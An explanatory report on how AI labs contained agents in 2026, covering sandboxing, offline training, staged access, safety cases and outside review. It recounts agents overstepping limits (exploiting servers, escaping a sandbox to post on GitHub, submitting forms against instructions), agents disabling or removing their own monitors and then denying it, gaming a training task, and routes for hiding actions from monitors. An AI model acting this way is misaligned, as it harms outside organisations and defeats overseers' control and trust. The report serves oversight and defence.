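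OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out other routes, and it relies on the monitors working. In early October, during ordinary coding work inside the company, one OpenAI agent turned off alerts to the security team. Another removed its own monitoring component and then denied it. Clubic quotes OpenAI's explanation that both had taken routine instructions as permission. Neither agent was in the offline world, but the cases show that a monitor needs protection from the agent it watches.

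Testing on copies was sensible because an attack on the real environment might have succeeded. A copy contains the mistakes that were in the original when it was copied, but not the changes that staff make to the original afterwards.

### Repairs and the restart

OpenAI patched its software, tightened the network limits on the remaining services and told the vendors what it had found. It added checks to its monitoring to catch models that try to coordinate. It also contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, the open-source project behind Docker. Many other companies use these projects, so the fixes also helped people outside OpenAI.

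The most serious flaw for outsiders was in Brotli, a compression library that Google developed and many web servers use. According to Diario TI, an attacker without an account could run code on an affected system by sending it malicious compressed data. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release corrected versions until October 21. The next day, researchers at the security company Imperva reported using the flaw to run code on a recent, unpatched version of Node.js, a popular system for running web applications.

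OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models on October 1. The agents had found fewer flaws as the campaign went on, which may mean that few were left, or only that these models had found what they could. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today, so it has reserved computing power for continuous attacks on its defences. The results are now part of its safety cases, the arguments and evidence it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

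OpenAI confirmed on November 18, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that training still had no live internet access. This restriction covers the research stage, and models gain wider access later. OpenAI has said it will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify a change, but it has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic restricted internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and for different reasons. Its review of test records had begun in July with hacking tests that were supposed to be offline. It later extended the review to tests in which Claude was allowed to use the web, such as searching for information, and to Claude's use inside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated October 9, describes four kinds of misconduct:

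- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web-fetching tool.

None of the reported tasks required an attack. In one, Claude Mythos Preview was using a scientific analysis tool on a university's website when the tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in one of the site's scripts and used it to run the calculation on the university's server. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes an unreleased model that could not open the practice version of a government form and instead submitted the form on the real agency's website.

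Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had instructions to fill in a form but not send it. It sent the form because it wrongly expected a confirmation page to follow. In a separate run, it submitted an invented witness account of an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police. The police system marked the message as spam, and it never reached the investigators. Anthropic told the police on October 8, after finishing its technical checks. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the police criticised a two-month delay.

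Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September, and says their real-world impact was minimal. That seems right for the cases it describes, though the false murder tip might have wasted detectives' time if the spam filter had not caught it.

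The way laboratories test models makes such cases likely. Anthropic runs a task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to find rare misconduct. If a model does something harmful in one run in a thousand, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in a hundred runs and about 63% in a thousand. When the runs use the live web, the harm found this way affects a real organisation.

Anthropic suspended live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company dropped some public tests and moved others offline. Anthropic is also fixing or removing training environments that reward a model for working around the limits of its tools, and extending its alignment training from coding to web search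 and computer use.

It also built tools that detect and block unsafe web activity, and these blocked every reported case when tested. This test was necessary but weak. The developers already knew about these cases, so the result does not predict how the tools would handle a new trick. It also does not show how often they block harmless activity. A better test would mix misconduct the developers had not seen with many ordinary web sessions.

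### What a stored web cannot measure

Anthropic's cases are useful for judging what testers lose by testing offline. The table shows how each kind of misconduct would appear in a test that used stored pages.

| Conduct on the live web | What an offline test can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands on a server | The attempt, which fails because a stored page has no server behind it | Whether the attack would have worked, and what the model would have done next |
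| Submitting a sensitive form | The submission, if the testers build a working imitation of the form | How the people who receive it respond |
| Getting around a token or fee | The attempt, if the testers build an imitation of the restriction | Weaknesses in real sites that the testers did not think of |
| Evading the fetch tool's limits | A request for a shortened link that the collection does not hold | Whether the evasion would have succeeded |

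Much of what the table lists as missing matters little for safety testing. A tester who wants to know whether Claude will send a form against instructions finds out when Claude presses the button, so the form doesn't have to reach a real police force. An imitation also lets the tester repeat the same situation exactly, which isn't possible on a website that keeps changing.

Testing offline loses more when the test measures skill. Real sites change their layout, log users out, run slowly and stop working halfway through a purchase. An agent has to notice these problems and recover, but a stored page has none of them unless testers add them. Testers will add the problems they know about, so an agent may do well offline and still fail on the first real site that behaves unexpectedly.

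Stored web pages also start going out of date as soon as someone copies them. ChatGPT's offline search, a separate product, has the same limitation. In its help pages, OpenAI recommends offline search for stable research topics but not for work that needs current information, a guarantee that a particular page is available, or evidence fit for an audit. A test built on stored pages can't measure how well a model follows a developing news story or checks whether a shop still has an item in stock.

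Human behavior is harder to reproduce offline than web pages. An attacker on the live web can see that one prompt injection has failed and write a better one. A project maintainer can ask an awkward question, as happened in AISI's July runs. Testers can have a second model play these parts, but the test then measures how the first model responds to another model's imitation of an attacker or a maintainer.

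A model may also detect that it is in a test from dead links, old dates and forums where nobody answers. Good behavior offline is therefore weaker evidence about a model's safety than bad behavior.

The same limits apply to training. A model that has only browsed stored pages first uses the live web when employees or customers begin to use it, and its mistakes then affect real accounts and people. This is the strongest argument against a permanent ban on live access, but it does not justify letting models practise on the public. Developers could first let a finished model read a few live sites through a proxy that blocks anything that sends or changes data.

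### How much separation is enough

For some time, members of the public had been urging OpenAI to unplug its models. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that almost every one of their posts drew five to ten such comments. The engineer thought the comments showed how little the public understood about training and testing these models. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* notes that the engineer nevertheless called the problem tractable.

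The commenters' case looks stronger after October than it did in September, because OpenAI now says that training does not need live internet access, which is much of what they had argued. The engineer was right that doing without live access would not be simple. OpenAI had to assemble an enormous store of pages and still found holes in what remained.

An air gap would go further by disconnecting the data centre itself. In an older post, *reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced ai*, OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term and preferred flexible network isolation that still allows AI systems to work offline.

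Steven Adler's objection that research teams would practically have to live in the data centres applies to this stronger version. OpenAI avoided that problem by letting its researchers control experiments remotely while the models have access only to the offline environment. Adler also doubted, in his interview with Fortune, that the security benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. Much of the benefit, however, does not depend on other companies. If OpenAI's agents had been unable to leave their environment in July, Hugging Face would have been safe from them whatever Anthropic or Google did. The competitive disadvantage does depend on rivals, because a company that slows its research may fall behind those that do not.

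The main evidence for more separation comes from OpenAI's own tests, in which nearly all the services that kept a connection were vulnerable. Some of those connections could probably be made safer without moving anyone to Iowa. Metrics and logs only have to travel outwards, so a data diode could carry them to a collection point that cannot send anything back to agents. Authentication requires a reply, but a laboratory could run that service inside the sealed cluster. Both changes would make daily work slower and more expensive, so they are easier to justify for hacking tests and the most capable models than for every experiment.

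Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued on a podcast in September that models on physically separated (air-gapped) computers might still find ways to communicate, for instance through heat. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*, accepts the physics but thinks more realistic dangers should come first. The record of 2026 supports this view, since agents got out through a package mirror and a name service, not through heat. A heat signal also reaches only nearby machines, so it could help two agents collude but would not by itself give them a route to somebody else's website.

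Outsiders have little way to check how well any of these arrangements work. OpenAI designed the attacks on its infrastructure, ran them and reported the results. Outsiders can use public records to confirm some of the flaws it found in open-source software, but not how its own network is configured. METR and Redwood Research carried out a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and published their findings on October 22. Diario TI, citing Reuters, reports that the two organisations found several new vulnerabilities, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes.

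## Widening access in stages before higher-risk use

A model that trains offline will eventually have to work on live systems. Staged expansion means granting tools, data or network access step by step, with evidence required before each step. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published a three-stage scheme of this kind for its own models. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage.

| Stage | Use | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
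|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and experiments | A sandbox, with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Practical work by OpenAI's employees | More of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure | Alignment, controls in the surrounding software, and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Work by customers and the public | Depends on the product; Codex can work on the user's own computer | Alignment and controls in the surrounding software |

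Early in training, nobody knows how reliably a model will behave as intended (its alignment), so OpenAI restricts what the model can reach. Practical work requires looser restrictions, which leaves the model's own behavior and the software around it to prevent more of the harm. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting the company's safety standards required more time.

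Internal deployment can be the most dangerous stage, even though it comes before release. An employee's agent may reach OpenAI's own infrastructure, which a customer's agent normally cannot. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that internal models increasingly help to build and monitor their successors. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. A model doing this kind of work could distort the results of safety experiments without contacting anything outside the company, so network controls would not stop it. The review before internal deployment should therefore be at least as strict as the one before release.

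### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, divides the decision among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The November scheme involves the same bodies, but OpenAI's judgments only "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so that review is optional.

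On September 28, OpenAI proposed firmer rules for training runs, under which several senior leaders would review each run and any one of them could veto it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The veto would give the head of safety more power than the advisory group has, because the leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

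The leaders in charge of a run should also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) describe emails in which two employees warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on time. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages. Performance reviews will change little if leaders gain more from releasing a model on time than they lose from a poor safety record.

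### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

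The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, and do not cover internal or external deployment. Their main requirements for a training run are:

- Developers should clean up the training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them. The automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, so that the model does not learn to disguise it.
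- Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which the run cannot continue.
- Saved versions of the model should attack the sandbox and every service that the model could touch, including the store of web pages.
- Monitoring should catch nearly all misconduct and page a person. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.
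- Transcripts should go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

A safety case for containing the repair agent might rest on four claims: the agent has no direct connection to outside systems, the services it can reach offer no other way out, an attempt to get out will raise an alert, and staff can stop the agent before it does harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. Before OpenAI's September incident, tests of the web filters would have supported the first claim but missed the route through the name service. A reviewer therefore has to look for routes missing from the argument as well as check the listed evidence. The fourth claim needs a drill, because the automatic stop failed in the same incident.

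A safety case can also go out of date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why it accepts a model's remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions that may invalidate that justification. For containment, those conditions would include a more capable model, a new service on the network or a change to the firewall. The framework also treats capability test results as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts may later improve the same model's performance.

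*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced on November 9 that links safety cases to the software that runs its models. Every research job that involves an agent must have an approved safety case. Control Room gives each job an identification number, which the job sends with every request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue. Staff or a monitoring system can stop a job by cancelling its number. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent answers to these checks to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

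This design doesn't depend on each research team writing its own stop button, but it provides no way to judge whether the safety case behind a job is sound.

### Capability thresholds and access stages

Most earlier policies focused on what a model could do. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three planned to test models for dangerous abilities during training and before and after deployment, and to halt if their safeguards were inadequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

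Capability thresholds can miss harm from a modest model with too much access. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented witness account, which took no special skill because the model had a working connection to their form. Access stages would catch that problem, but they also need capability tests because a sandbox that contains one model may not contain the next.

Anthropic's closest counterpart to OpenAI's scheme is its rule that tests may use live internet access only after there is evidence that the safeguards work. An evaluator can loosen one of AISI's three kinds of isolation while holding the others fixed, although the three are not stages.

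### What the product's software changes

OpenAI's reliance on surrounding software in the later stages has some experimental support. In ExploitGym, OpenAI measured fewer out-of-bounds attacks with ChatGPT's software. The rate also fell in preliminary experiments with Codex's harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, and its system prompt, whose standing instructions include staying within bounds. In those experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline, which used the simpler prompts that OpenAI gives research models.

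OpenAI reported the result as a ratio and did not give the baseline rate. Suppose the model attacked outside systems in 40% of the baseline runs. It might then do so in just under 0.4% of runs with the Codex software, or nearly 40 in 10,000. That would be a large improvement, but one successful attack can be enough if agents share what they find, as they did in July.

The finding shows that the same model can behave very differently in a test and in a product, so a high rate of misconduct in a bare test is a poor estimate of the rate customers will see. Good conduct in Codex likewise doesn't justify relaxing the sandbox for a test with safeguards off. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when an attacker controls the instructions.

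OpenAI did not separate the harness's effect from the prompt's, or report whether the model still solved as many of the permitted tasks. If instructions to respect boundaries leave the model's hacking score unchanged, evaluators can keep those instructions and remove only the classifiers that block hacking. If the score falls, they have to choose between a safer test and a better measure of the most a model can do. They could find out whether it falls by running the same solvable tasks in a sealed environment with and without the instructions.

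OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some transcripts from the attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. How much harm it would have prevented depends on whether it flagged the early actions, before the agents had shared credentials with one another.

### An illustrative plan for the repair agent

Suppose a company wants the repair agent to answer bug reports through an issue-tracker MCP server. The plan below and its numbers are invented, and a company with more sensitive data would need stricter numbers. From the fourth step on, requests pass through a gateway and a proxy that limit the agent to its task.

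| Access added | Evidence required first | Approver | Stop condition | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated tool: the tracker's replies are invented and no command runs | A written list of the tools, data and destinations that the task needs | The project's manager | The agent tries to use anything not on the list | End the session; there is nothing to repair |
| 2. Disposable server: real MCP software and an invented tracker, with no network outside the sandbox | 500 simulated reports, 100 of them with hidden instructions, and no call outside the task | A security engineer from another team | Any attempt to leave the sandbox or change its rules | Destroy the sandbox and return to step 1 |
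| 3. Cached web: a read-only store of manuals and forum pages | A known solution works for every task, and a search from inside the sandbox finds no way out | The same security engineer | Contact with anything beyond the store, or a message left for another run | Disconnect the store and return to step 2 |
| 4. One live destination: the company's real tracker, limited to a test project | A map of everything the tracker can contact, and a drill in which staff stop a run within a minute | The network reviewer and the tracker's owner, each with a veto | The proxy refuses a request, or monitoring fails | Cancel the token, restore the test project from a backup and return to step 3 |
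| 5. Limited real use: one project and up to 20 replies a day, with a person approving each | Two weeks in the test project without a call outside the task | The head of the product, with a veto for the head of security | A draft contains private data, or nobody acknowledges an alert within ten minutes | Cancel the token, correct any bad replies, tell the people affected and return to step 4 |

After a stop, the company should find out why it happened and gather new evidence for that step. Otherwise a team could return to the previous step for an afternoon and then try again.

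The 500 clean runs cannot confidently rule out a misconduct rate of about 0.6%. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misconduct in 500 is (1 − *p*)^500, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. At 20 replies a day, that rate would mean a bad reply about every eight days. The calculation assumes that the simulated reports resemble real ones. For both reasons, a person still checks each reply in the fifth step.

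Every task needs a known solution because blocked agents look for other ways to finish. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to set a post on a practice social media site to a particular time, but the site had no control for this. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, and used them to change the time, which the training process rewarded.

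The fourth step needs a map because a tracker has connections of its own. A comment in a test project may email everyone who follows the project, or trigger a program that builds and publishes software. The tracker's owner can turn these features off for the test project, but some have to stay on in real use, and nobody can recall a sent email.

### When good conduct does not carry over

A serious objection to widening access in stages is that each stage tests the agent with less access than the next one gives it. An agent may leave other projects alone only because it cannot reach them, then interfere with them as soon as it can.

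OpenAI reported a case like this on July 20, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees were making limited use of a model built for very long tasks when it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* reports that researchers had told it to post some results only on Slack. The project's own instructions called for posting them on GitHub, so the model spent over an hour looking for a way around its sandbox and then published them there. Earlier models would usually have stopped at the restriction, according to OpenAI's statement in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*

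OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and retrained the model to keep track of instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can end it. Employees then regained limited access. OpenAI argues that it could find and fix the problems because the deployment was small and monitored. This is a fair defence of staged access, since a full release would have exposed many more people to the same faults. But the model had already published something it was told to keep internal, so even a limited stage needs a working sandbox boundary.

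Giving an agent more time to work also widens its access. In ExploitGym, the longer OpenAI's agents could work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. A team that tests the repair agent for ten minutes at a time has little evidence about how it will behave over a weekend. The team should extend the time limit as a separate step, without changing the agent's other permissions.

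### When a model recognises the test

A model might also behave well because it knows it is being tested. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, reports that models that often reasoned about how a task would be monitored or scored respected warnings more in production than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made those models' conduct look worse than it was.

OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. One plausible explanation is that a model treats a warning in an obvious exercise as part of the puzzle, much as Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking while insisting that it was in a simulation. A different kind of test could have the opposite effect, so the finding does not mean that tests always overstate how badly a model will behave.

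Models that did better in OpenAI's tests still tended to do better in production, so tests can help a company choose between two models even when they give the wrong rate of misconduct for both. For a decision about access, the rate matters more than the ranking, and a company can measure it only by observing the model under real conditions.

More realistic tests help in the meantime. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations, with private details protected, and lets a new model respond. For coding agents, it simulates the tool calls. OpenAI found that models were less likely to recognise these replays as tests. The company in the example could do the same in its first step by using old bug reports with customers' names replaced. The company would have to keep updating the reports, because OpenAI warns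 that newer models can spot flaws in a test environment that older models missed.

### When reviews become routine

Reviewers who approve every application may stop reading them carefully, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts. The plan above needs only five decisions, but a laboratory that runs thousands of jobs cannot review each one as carefully. Control Room can require a safety case, but staff can still copy the same one from job to job.

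OpenAI's main safeguard against complacency is outside review. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training.

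Apollo Research's assignment is the closest to a test of a safety case. A team of six will spend four months checking four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the team finds that the third claim is false, OpenAI will learn that a model passed a review it should have failed.

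The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give assessors the same access as employees.

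A smaller company can't invite four research organisations to inspect its bug-fixing agent, but it can make approvals expire, so that someone has to justify them again after the company adds a new model or connection. It can also test its reviewers by occasionally submitting an application with a planted fault, such as a map that omits the tracker's email notifications, and checking whether anyone rejects it.
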